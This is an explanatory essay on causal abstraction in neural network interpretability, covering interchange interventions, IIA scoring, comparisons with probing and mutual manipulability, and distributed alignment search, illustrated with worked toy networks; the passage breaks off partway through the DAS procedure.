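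- A low-level model contains the 10,000 pixels of a square image, each black or white. A high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half contains at least 2,500 black ones. Nobody can set one count and leave the other completely free, so some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart.

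Both are still τ-abstractions for a suitable set of interventions, such as setting mass, velocity and height all at once. Beckers and Halpern expect some applications to need this weaker notion.

The pair-equality network has the same problem as the moving object. If someone sets only unit 1 to 0, B1 could still be 1 or 0, depending on unit 2, so the rule maps this intervention to "do nothing". But if the first pair is 1, 0, the intervention makes units 1 and 2 equal, which changes B1 from 0 to 1. Taken literally, strong abstraction therefore excludes the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this by counting only interventions that set all the units aligned with a variable, so an experimenter has to set units 1 and 2 together and may not set units 5 to 8.

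### A separate group of units for each variable

Constructive abstraction is Beckers and Halpern's strictest notion, and they expected it to be the most common in practice. It also requires τ to determine the value of each high-level variable from that variable's own non-empty group of low-level variables, using a separate rule for each group. No two groups may overlap, and the high-level model ignores any low-level variables left over. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which restates these definitions for neural networks, notes that the separate rules completely determine τ. The alignment table for the pair-equality network has this form, with units 5 to 8 left over.

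In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, H is a constructive abstraction of L if τ and ω both come from such an alignment and the exact-transformation equation holds. They also allow rules that leave some values untranslated, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every value. The pair-equality network needs this allowance because the equation holds only if the rule for B1 covers just the values that units 1 and 2 take on some input. On binary inputs, the two units are never both 1. If an experimenter forced them to be, and the rule covered that case, it would count them as equal, but d₁ would be 2. If the second pair were equal, Y would then be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network would answer "different", whereas the algorithm would answer "same".

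The 2023 paper on the larger network breaks any alignment down into three operations. Applied to the pair-equality network, they are:

- Marginalisation removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Here it removes units 5 to 8, so that Y depends directly on units 1 to 4.
- Variable merge combines each group into one variable. Units 1 and 2 become a single variable whose value is a pair of numbers.
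- Value merge treats different values as the same. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal", so the model no longer records which of the two inputs was larger.

When these operations work, they leave the algorithm. They don't always produce an abstraction, because a merge can discard a difference that matters later. Suppose X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2. If a researcher merges the two values of X but keeps those of Y apart, then Y can be 2 or 3 while its only cause always has the same value, so no high-level mechanism could predict Y. In the pair-equality network, merging (1, 0) with (0, 1) is safe because everything downstream depends only on the sum of the two values.

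It is less clear whether constructive abstraction excludes anything that strong abstraction allows. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, offer counterexamples in which two units jointly encode two high-level variables. For instance, if the units hold *a* and *b*, the high-level variables might be *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Each variable depends on both units, so the units can't be divided into separate groups, one for each variable.

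This is not a constructive abstraction, and it doesn't seem to be a strong one in Beckers and Halpern's sense either. Strong abstraction requires a low-level counterpart for "set *a* + *b* to 5 and leave *a* − *b* alone", but their low-level interventions can only fix *a*, *b* or both. Fixing one unit makes the difference depend on the sum, and fixing both determines the sum and the difference. The example refutes the conjecture only if experimenters may also intervene on combinations of units. Interpretability researchers want such interventions because trained networks often store values in combinations of units. They make these interventions possible by applying a change of coordinates to the units before choosing the groups.

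Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a mechanism-level kind of abstraction that is stricter than constructive abstraction. It compares individual mechanisms as well as the outcomes of interventions, so each high-level mechanism must correspond to an arrangement of low-level mechanisms that does the same job after translation. They found that Englberger and Dhami's definition of abstraction, once corrected, is this stricter kind. The pair-equality network appears to satisfy it for the values that occur on binary inputs. The mechanisms of units 1 and 2 do the job of B1's mechanism, those of units 3 and 4 do the job of B2's, and the second layer and the output together do the job of C's. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this requirement.

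## Interchange interventions and how their accuracy is measured

The exact-transformation equation covers every intervention that has a translation, but in a trained network nobody knows in advance which activations stand for which values of a high-level variable. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only activations that the network produces on some input. The researcher chooses which units to align with each variable, then runs both models on the same inputs to match activations to values. If the algorithm's variable is 0 on an input, the aligned units' activations on that input count as 0.

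### The procedure

To test one high-level variable, the researcher does the following:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the components aligned with the variable.
3. Run the network on the base, but fix those components at the recorded values and let everything downstream respond.
4. Record the output and translate it into one of the algorithm's answers.
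5. Do the same in the algorithm: run it on the source, note the variable's value, then run it on the base with the variable fixed at that value.
6. Compare the two answers. The intervention succeeds if they agree.

In the pair-equality network, units 3 and 4 go with B2, which records whether the second pair is equal. Take 1, 0, 1, 1 as the base and 0, 0, 0, 1 as the source:

| Run | Units 1 and 2 | Units 3 and 4 | Y | Network's answer | B1 and B2 | Algorithm's answer |
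|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | different | 0, 1 | different |
| Source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | different | 1, 0 | different |
| Base with the source's second pair | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | same | 0, 0 | same |

After the swap, the network answers "same", as if both pairs were unequal, which is what the algorithm predicts. Neither input gives that answer by itself.

### The formula

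Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions that succeed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined it for a single high-level variable. Let N(b, s) be the network's output on base b when the aligned components have their values from source s, and let H(b, s) be the algorithm's output after the matching intervention. The function κ (kappa) translates network outputs into answers, for example by picking the answer with the highest score. With n possible inputs,

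IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[κ(N(b, s)) = H(b, s)]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sums run over every base and every source. If each input is used only as its own source, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The pair-equality network has 16 possible inputs, which makes 256 ordered base-source pairs for each variable. Every intervention succeeds, so the IIA is 100 per cent. In half of the base-source pairs, the base and the source have the same value of the variable, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will not change. Some of these interventions still change activations. For example, if the first pair is 1, 0 in the base and 0, 1 in the source, units 1 and 2 trade values but B1 remains 0.

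These no-change pairs can inflate the score of a bad alignment. Suppose a researcher matches B1 with unit 7, which carries the right information but shares its role with other units. The alignment succeeds on all 128 pairs where the answer should stay the same, but on only 32 of the 128 where it should flip. Its IIA is 62.5 per cent, and 128 of its 160 successes come from the no-change pairs.

A network can also answer every input correctly and still score below 100 per cent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built one that takes two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units compute 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The proposed algorithm stores *p* in one variable and *q* in another, then checks whether both are 1. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, replacing the first unit's base value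 with its source value should give "true". But the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". Each unit normally includes a small contribution from the other input, and the sum can't exceed 1 without those contributions.

Of the 32 possible interventions, 26 succeed, which gives an IIA of 81.25 per cent, but the network matches the algorithm in only two of the eight cases where the algorithm predicts "true". A single training step that penalised wrong answers after a swap raised the IIA to 100 per cent without changing the network's ordinary behaviour.

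Language models have too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers score a random sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a standard bound showing that about 4,600 independently drawn pairs are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the measured score is within two percentage points of the true one. The guarantee does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops sampling when it looks good.

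### What the formula leaves unchecked

IIA compares only outputs, whereas the definition of causal abstraction requires all the high-level variables to match. This makes no difference if the algorithm has just one intermediate variable, because the intervention fixes that variable in both models and leaves only the output to compare. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore reduce the algorithm to one intermediate variable at a time before testing it.

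When an algorithm has two intermediate variables, a high score for one of them alone doesn't support the whole algorithm. For example, an algorithm for the shopping total might first compute S = *x* + *y*, then T = S + *z*, and finally add the delivery charge. The made-up network could have a unit A that holds *x* + *y* and feeds the output, and an extra unit that computes *x* + *y* + *z* directly from the prices but has no effect on the output. S is aligned with A, and T with the extra unit. Swapping A always produces the total that the algorithm predicts, so S scores 100 per cent. In the algorithm, however, T changes whenever S does, while the extra unit keeps its old value when A is swapped. Testing T would expose the mistake, because swapping the extra unit doesn't change the output.

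Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the answer the algorithm gives after each intervention, not the algorithm's variables, mechanisms or causal graph, so any other rule that gave the same answers would work just as well. Their own method drops the algorithm, and the researcher instead supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, similarly treat a high IIA as supporting a match on the tested pairs, but not as establishing an abstraction by itself.

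### The difference from activation patching

Steps 1 to 3 are activation patching. An interchange experiment differs from ordinary patching in what the researcher does with the result.

In a patching experiment like the one with the Louvre and the Colosseum, the usual question is how far the patch shifts the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a common score for this:

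recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". The clean run is about the Louvre, the corrupted run is about the Colosseum, and the patched run is the corrupted run with the inserted activation. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the preference completely. A high score shows that the component matters, but it doesn't show whether the component holds the landmark or the name of its city, because either would lead to "Paris".

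An interchange experiment needs a prediction for each swap, and competing hypotheses often predict different answers. Muratore and Mathis give an example with multiple-choice questions. In the base question, the four options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, so the answer is C. In the source question, they are labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct, so the answer is D. If a component holds the position of the correct option, swapping in its value from the source question should make the model answer A, the fourth label in the base question. If it holds the letter, the model should answer D. A researcher who measured only how far the swap moved the model towards D might conclude that a component holding the position does nothing.

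In the pair-equality example, the recovery score is undefined because the base and the source both give an output of 0.01, which makes the denominator zero. The algorithm still gives a definite prediction, and the network's output matches it.

The algorithm also predicts when a swap should not change the answer. For example, swapping the component that is supposed to encode a place's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language. A component that changes both answers fails the language test, even though it would score highly in a patching study that used only the continent question.

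### The 2021 study of language inference

Interchange interventions began in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied how a network handles negation in this task. The first large application came in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, 2021).

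The study used artificial sentences full of quantifiers, adjectives and negations, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". A known algorithm can determine how two such sentences relate. It works out how each word in one sentence relates to its counterpart in the other, then combines these relations into relations between phrases and eventually between the whole sentences. The researchers trained two networks on the hardest version of the dataset. BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text, got 88.5 per cent of the test examples right. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, got 46.3 per cent.

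They then asked whether the networks had learned parts of the algorithm. They reported results for thirteen candidate variables, including the relation between the two verbs and the relation between the two object noun phrases, and tested each in a version of the algorithm with no other intermediate variable. In a simplified example from the paper, "some happy baker" contradicts "no baker", and the noun phrases are related because every happy baker is a baker. If a swap reverses that relation, the algorithm treats the pair like "some baker" and "no happy baker", and its answer changes to "neutral".

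For each variable, the researchers searched dozens of places in BERT, mostly at the words the variable depends on. At each place, they tried all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions, rather than reporting IIA, which came later. They also required at least one swap in the group to change the predicted answer, because otherwise a place with no influence on the output could have produced a large group.

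| Variable | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Relation between negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Relation between object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Relation between verbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Relation between subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Each percentage is the largest group's share of the 1,000 examples. The best result came from BERT's fourth layer, at the object adjective of the first sentence, where the group contained 383 examples. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, on those examples, BERT computes the relation between the object noun phrases at that location and uses it to reach its answer. They described BERT as partially realising the algorithm and found no comparable structure in the LSTM.

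They also tried 22 variants of the object noun phrase hypothesis, made by adding a word to the phrases or leaving out one or two. All did worse than the original, some only slightly. Adding the subject noun of the first sentence gave 37.2 per cent, so the experiment barely distinguishes that variant from the original.

The training makes the positive result less surprising. Besides whole sentences, the training data included matching phrases from inside them, labelled with the relations that the algorithm computes. This directly encouraged BERT to work out the intermediate relations. When the researchers left these phrases out, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent. But the LSTM was trained with the same labels and showed almost no sign of using the relations as the algorithm does.

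Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, returned to grouping examples because a single IIA score doesn't show where a hypothesis fails. They trained a small language model to compute "(*a* and *b*) or *c*" and found a place that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78 per cent. The swaps worked well within a group consisting mostly of inputs for which "*a* and *b*" was false. On those inputs the final answer is *c*, so a place that tracks only *c* would appear to hold the answer. From the grouping, the researchers could tell that their hypothesis was missing the variable "*a* and *b*".

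### Why probing was not enough

To probe a network, a researcher trains a small classifier to read a property from the activations at one place. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present there, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

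The 2021 paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the third, and a further unit holds the sum of all three. The output copies only this last unit. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly. To test whether the network uses that sum, take 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, and swap the unit that holds it. The output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the network uses the sum, but it stays at 6.

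Similarly, probes of BERT could read the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every place the researchers examined, but interventions showed that only a few of those places affected the answer in the predicted way. The contrast was weaker for relations between single nouns, verbs or adjectives, where probing and interventions showed similar trends. The researchers argued that interventions also reveal how the network uses the information. If the sum of the first two numbers passes every test at some place, then the network isn't using that place to carry the third number, even if a probe can read the third number there.

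## What the mapping requirement adds and what it leaves out

An interchange experiment requires much more than mutual manipulability does, but a network can pass the test of causal abstraction and still need further testing, so causal abstraction is not simply the stronger standard. The pair-equality network is small enough to check this by hand.

The results below are calculations from the definitions. No published paper seems to apply both standards to one network, but two arguments together come close. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) argues that matched interlevel experiments establish causal mediation, meaning that the input affects the output through the component. In their 2023 paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues treat mediation analysis as a special case of abstraction, in which the high-level model has only three variables, for the input, the component and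 the output. On this reading, the matched experiments are a very undemanding abstraction test, because the middle variable is the component's activation and nobody has to say what that activation represents.

### One unit of a pair

In the pair-equality network, unit 1 is 1 only if the first pair is 1, 0, and unit 2 is 1 only if it is 0, 1. Consider unit 1 by itself, and keep the second pair at 1, 1 so that the background stays the same in every experiment:

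- Detection: on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, unit 1 is active and the network answers "different".
- Inhibition: on the same input, setting unit 1 to 0 changes the answer to "same".
- Stimulation: on 0, 0, 1, 1 the answer is "same", and setting unit 1 to 1 changes it to "different".

The experimenter uses only values that the unit takes on ordinary inputs, so the matching condition holds too. Unit 1 therefore passes all the matched experiments. It also passes mutual manipulability, because changing the first pair can change the unit and changing the unit can change the answer.

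Suppose a researcher concludes that unit 1 is where the network stores whether the first pair is equal, and aligns B1 with it alone. A swap then sets unit 1 to its source value but leaves unit 2 at its base value. The rest of the network receives only their sum, d₁, which should be 0 if the source's first pair is equal and positive if it is unequal. The table gives d₁ after each possible swap.

| First pair of the base | Source 0, 0 | Source 1, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 0, 1 |
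|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 0, 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 2 | 1 |

A sum of 2 never occurs on an ordinary input, but it leads to the same answers as a sum of 1. Eleven of the 16 entries are therefore right. A wrong entry produces a wrong answer whatever the second pair is, so the IIA is 11/16, or about 69 per cent. A unit with no effect on the output would still score 50 per cent. The answer flips in only four of the eight combinations where it should.

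All five errors involve unit 2. When the source pair is 0, 1, only unit 2 encodes the inequality, and the swap does not transfer it. When the base pair is 0, 1, unit 2 still encodes the base's inequality after the swap. The translation also fails, because unit 1 is 0 both for an equal pair and for the pair 0, 1, so no rule can translate that 0 into a single value of B1. Geiger and colleagues point out that an alignment fails whenever two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the high-level variable, so the exact definition rules out this alignment without the need to run a swap.

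The matched experiments correctly show that unit 1 helps the network compare the pairs. But they don't show that it works together with unit 2, what its zeros mean, or how the output depends on the two units together. Unit 2 passes the same experiments, and a list of relevant units would include both even if they did unrelated jobs. The mapping specifies that units 1 and 2 belong together, that equal values in them mean the first pair is equal, and that the output depends on whether the result for the first pair matches the result for the second.

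*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake. A researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and reports having found *the* mechanism. The experiment shows only that this intervention is enough to shift the output on average. Other components might serve the same function, as unit 2 does here when the pair is 0, 1.

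A low score isn't evidence that a unit is irrelevant, though, because IIA scores a component together with a claim about what it holds. Suppose the researcher replaces B1 with two variables, one for "the first pair is 1, 0" and one for "the first pair is 0, 1", and has the algorithm treat the pair as unequal if either is on. Aligned with the first of these, unit 1 gets all 16 combinations right, including the one with a sum of 2. The network hasn't changed, so the earlier low score came from a wrong claim about what unit 1 holds.

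### Working units that the algorithm leaves out

Geiger and colleagues note that no high-level variable corresponds to the second layer in the perfect alignment for this network. But units 5 and 6 pass every test that unit 1 passes.

Unit 5 is 1 only if the first pair is unequal and the second is equal. It is active on 1, 0, 1, 1, and setting it to 0 changes the answer from "different" to "same". On 0, 0, 1, 1, setting it to 1 does the reverse. Unit 6 behaves in the same way with the pairs exchanged. Removing both units makes the network answer "same" to every input, so it gets only eight of the 16 right. An explanation of how the network does the task that omits these units leaves out the main step, which is comparing the pairs with each other.

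Units 7 and 8 are a harder case. They copy d₁ and d₂, and the output subtracts 99 per cent of each. If only the second pair is unequal, setting unit 7 to 1 changes the answer from "different" to "same". The first pair also affects unit 7, so unit 7 passes mutual manipulability. But setting it to 0 changes the size of the output and never the answer, so it fails the inhibition experiment if the phenomenon is which answer the network gives. If both units were deleted, the output would be |d₁ − d₂|, and all 16 answers would still be right. Whether these units are parts of the mechanism depends on which criterion one applies and how one describes the output. The alignment leaves them out either way, and its score is 100 per cent.

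Marginalisation, the step that removes unaligned units, incorporates the computation of units 5 to 8 into the rule that C is 1 if B1 equals B2. It would remove a dead unit, like unit E in the shopping network, in the same way. A unit's absence from a perfect alignment therefore doesn't show that the unit is irrelevant.

A unit's place in the alignment also doesn't show that the unit is relevant. If we add a ninth hidden unit that copies the first input and has no outgoing connections, we can put it in B1's group with units 1 and 2 and use a translation rule that ignores it. Every swap now moves three units instead of two, but the outputs are the same as before and the IIA stays at 100 per cent. The definition of constructive abstraction doesn't require a group to be small. Baumgartner and Casini included a minimality condition in their theory of constitution to exclude such irrelevant parts,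 and causal abstraction has no equivalent. Craver's norm was that an explanation should describe all and only the relevant components, but a perfect IIA doesn't guarantee that the alignment includes all of them or that it excludes irrelevant ones.

### Algorithms with nothing inside

A high-level model can leave out every internal step. For the pair-equality task, it could consist of one variable for the four objects and one for the answer. As Geiger and colleagues observe, such a model can represent any input-output behaviour. Since it has no intermediate variable to swap, the only possible interventions are changes of input, and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy. Every network that solves the task therefore scores 100 per cent, whether it compares the pairs or looks up the answer in a table of 16 entries.

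In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) call a model without internal structure "trivially faithful". They add that a hypothesis with more structure has more chances to be wrong.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows how much a two-variable model can miss. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and check the result and two that use counting to detect duplicates. They then produced 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. A model that contains only the list and the answer fits all 600 networks about equally well. Their own method, which also compares the networks' internal activations, separated the two approaches.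 On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

An explanation that looks detailed can fall into the same category. LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, fits a simpler model to a network's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. The simpler model may be a decision tree with many branches, but LIME compares only the tree's outputs with the network's, so the branches need not correspond to anything inside the network. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat LIME as a test of a two-variable model.

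Adding an intermediate variable doesn't always help. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They then tested several algorithms, each with one intermediate variable, at each of the model's 12 layers. Some variables held a single number, some the sum of two, and one the sum of all three. Each swap applied a learned change of coordinates to the layer and then replaced 256 of the new coordinates.

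The single-number variables fitted well up to the fourth layer, so Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network had not yet begun to add. But the variable for the complete sum fitted every layer perfectly, including those four. This happened because the swapped coordinates carried everything about the source that affected the answer, so the network went on to solve the source problem and gave the source's total. Pîslar and colleagues call the complete-sum model trivial as well. Its perfect score shows that the coordinates are enough to determine the answer, but not that the addition has happened.

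The same trick works on the pair-equality network. A researcher can choose an algorithm with one intermediate variable, "the two pairs show the same relation", and align that variable with all four units of the first layer. All 256 swaps then succeed, because each produces the source's answer. But no unit in that layer receives inputs from both pairs, so none can compare them. The comparison happens in the researcher's rule for translating the four activations into "same" or "different".

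### How the two standards are related

Neither standard implies the other. Unit 1 passes mutual manipulability and the matched experiments, but it fails as a location for B1. Conversely, the network matches the three-step algorithm perfectly, but this leaves the status of units 5 and 6 open. The two-variable model also matches perfectly and has no parts to test.

If a group of units scores 100 per cent for some variable, and at least one swap is supposed to change the answer, the group as a whole passes mutual manipulability. That swap does change the answer, so changing the group changes the behaviour. The group must also have had different values on the base and the source, because otherwise the swap would have done nothing, so changing the input changes the group. Some members of the group, like the idle ninth unit, may still fail the test individually.

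The argument needs only one successful swap that changes the network's answer, not a perfect score. The 2021 study of language inference in BERT required at least one swap that changed the predicted answer, which in effect built mutual manipulability into the test. This also shows that mutual manipulability, the older criterion, requires much less of a component than an algorithm's full set of predictions does. But a researcher can apply it to any unit without first guessing what the unit does.

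Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity an experiment is meant to measure, which interventions it uses, and which hypotheses cannot be distinguished by its results. They call these hypotheses an equivalence class, and illustrate the idea with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can't tell the filings apart by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet.

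Mutual manipulability cannot distinguish the two versions of the shopping network. A perfect IIA distinguishes between hypotheses about what a unit holds, but not between two pair-equality networks whose second layers compute the same answers in different ways.

Researchers often leave these limits unstated. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. An early statement about IIA can also be read this way. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues wrote that when the score is 1, the causal model explains how the network behaves, "providing a clear window into the network itself". For the three-step algorithm, that is true of the route from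 the inputs to B1 and B2 and of their joint effect on the answer, but not of the second layer. The two-variable model shows nothing about the network's internal workings.

### How detailed the algorithm should be

A defender of causal abstraction can fairly reply that these gaps come from the chosen algorithm, and that if the second layer matters, one should test an algorithm that has variables for it. This worked for unit 1, which got a perfect score once the algorithm had a variable for the pair 1, 0.

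The mapping requirement is harder to meet for the second layer. An obvious attempt adds two variables, "only the first pair is unequal", aligned with unit 5, and "only the second pair is unequal", aligned with unit 6. The algorithm outputs "different" if either is on. Each variable scores 15/16, about 94 per cent. For unit 5, the swap fails when both pairs are unequal in the base and only the first is unequal in the source. The swap turns on unit 5 and its variable, so the algorithm outputs "different". But units 7 and 8 are also on, and together they subtract 1.98 from unit 5's contribution of 1, so the network still outputs "same".

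To get back to 100 per cent, the algorithm also needs variables for units 7 and 8, even though deleting those units would not change any ordinary answer. The algorithm now answers "different" if at least one of units 5 and 6 is on, and at least as many of those two are on as of units 7 and 8. This rule correctly predicts the result of every swap, but it is little more than the network's last line of arithmetic put into words, and one would be unlikely to think of it from the task alone. If we keep adding detail, the network ends up as its own high-level model. Sun and Toneva accept that this counts as an interpretation, but call it "not very useful".

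So the reply needs a rule for where to stop between two variables and the network's full thirteen, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't provide one. Geiger and colleagues mention an idea from the philosophy of causation, that a cause should be proportional to its effect. If a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say that the crimson colour caused the peck, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Similarly, when unit 1 is on and the network outputs "different", the pair 0, 1 would have produced the same output through unit 2. This favours B1 over separate variables for the two kinds of unequal pair.

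Proportionality works well for removing unnecessary detail, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much detail to keep. If we only want to explain the answer, the most proportional cause is whether the two pairs show the same relation, and a model with only that variable is one of the trivial ones.

The minimum has to come from the purpose of the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single true way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. A researcher needs only B1 and B2 to predict what happens when the network misjudges one of the pairs, but needs units 5 and 6 to know what damage would make it answer "same" to everything.

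It is better for researchers to choose a hypothesis's level of detail before they run the test. Pîslar and colleagues found a trade-off between how much a hypothesis explains and its IIA, so anyone who chooses the level afterwards can raise the score by explaining less.

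## Distributed representations and the search for parts

The pair-equality network was easy to align with its algorithm because its designers gave each pair of objects its own units. Training rarely produces such a clear separation, and a trained network can follow the same three steps without a separate group of units for B1 or B2. Researchers can often still find the variables by describing the activations differently, but then it is less clear that they have found parts of the network.

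Mechanists expect to be able to divide a mechanism into parts and identify what each part does. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two steps in the search for a mechanism. Decomposition divides what the system does into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part. In the worm, the operations include detecting a touch, passing on the signal and driving the muscles, and biologists can point to the cells responsible for each. Bechtel and Richardson treated both steps as working assumptions that can fail, and discussed artificial neural networks as systems where both might fail.

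In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Smolensky and others argued that trained networks tend to use distributed representations, as Geiger and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper on implementation. In these representations, each value is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. If so, a network might carry out recognisable operations that can't be located by listing units.

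### A value that neither unit holds

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose a shop charges 2 for gift wrapping and 6 for express delivery. Let *g* be 1 if the customer orders gift wrapping and 0 otherwise, and let *e* do the same for express delivery. A made-up network computes the extra charge, 2*g* + 6*e*, using two hidden units (0.71 is the sine and cosine of 45 degrees, rounded):

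- unit 1 = 0.71 × (*g* − *e*)
- unit 2 = 0.71 × (*g* + *e*)
- charge = −2.83 × unit 1 + 5.66 × unit 2

| *g* | *e* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 8 |

Neither unit alone shows whether the customer ordered gift wrapping. Unit 1 is 0 whether the order includes both options or neither, and unit 2 is 0.71 whichever single option the customer chose. But the two units together determine *g*, because 0.71 × (unit 1 + unit 2) = *g*. Similarly, 0.71 × (unit 2 − unit 1) = *e*.

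Geometrically, these two formulas rotate the axes by 45 degrees. If we plot unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis, each order is a point. Rotating the axes leaves the points where they are but gives them new coordinates, *g* and *e*.

An interchange intervention shows why the choice of axes matters. Suppose the base is an order with only express delivery and the source is an order with only gift wrapping. Replacing *g* in the base with its value from the source should give an order with both options, which costs 8. Swapping unit 1 gives a charge of 2, and swapping unit 2 gives 6. But swapping the first new coordinate and converting back sets unit 1 to 0 and unit 2 to 1.41, which gives the correct charge of 8. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, the IIA for *g* is 25 per cent with either unit and 100 per cent with the new coordinate. Swapping either unit gives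 the right charge only when the base and source are the same order, so the swap changes nothing. Both units nevertheless pass the mutual manipulability test.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a similar example with an angle of 20 degrees. Their network answers every input correctly but fails the interchange test when it is applied unit by unit. After a rotation, the network passes perfectly. They call the negative result spurious because it rested on an unjustified assumption that the variables would line up with single units.

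### Abstraction after a change of coordinates

A change of coordinates is a reversible redescription of a model's variables. Each setting of the old variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the new ones, so no information is lost, whereas constructive abstraction discards detail.

The earlier theory had no place for quantities like *g*, because a hard intervention fixes a unit at a constant. No pair of constants can add gift wrapping and leave the delivery option unchanged for every order. To set *g* to 1, an experimenter has to set unit 1 to 0.71 × (1 − *e*) and unit 2 to 0.71 × (1 + *e*), and these values depend on the order the network is processing. Geiger and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on the general theory, therefore allow interventions that turn a unit's old mechanism into a new one instead of replacing it with a constant. They require these interventions to behave like hard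 ones in other respects. For instance, setting *g* and then *e* must have the same result as setting *e* and then *g*. When they do behave this way, one can treat them as hard interventions on the new coordinates.

The definition of causal abstraction then only needs to allow for a change of coordinates. A high-level model H is an abstraction of L in this broader sense if some permitted change turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues propose using this to define implementation, so that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system in this sense. The proposal depends heavily on which changes are permitted. Rotations are a modest choice, and the more a change can bend and stretch the space of activations, the easier it is to find a match.

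### Distributed alignment search

In the shopping example we knew the angle because we had chosen it. With a trained network, researchers have to find the rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that each high-level variable should get, and then proceeds as follows:

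1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the layer's activations in both runs.
2. Apply the same rotation to both sets of activations.
3. In the rotated base, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source. Leave the other coordinates alone.
4. Apply the reverse rotation, put the result back into the layer and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the network's output with the answer the algorithm gives after the matching swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to make that answer more probable.
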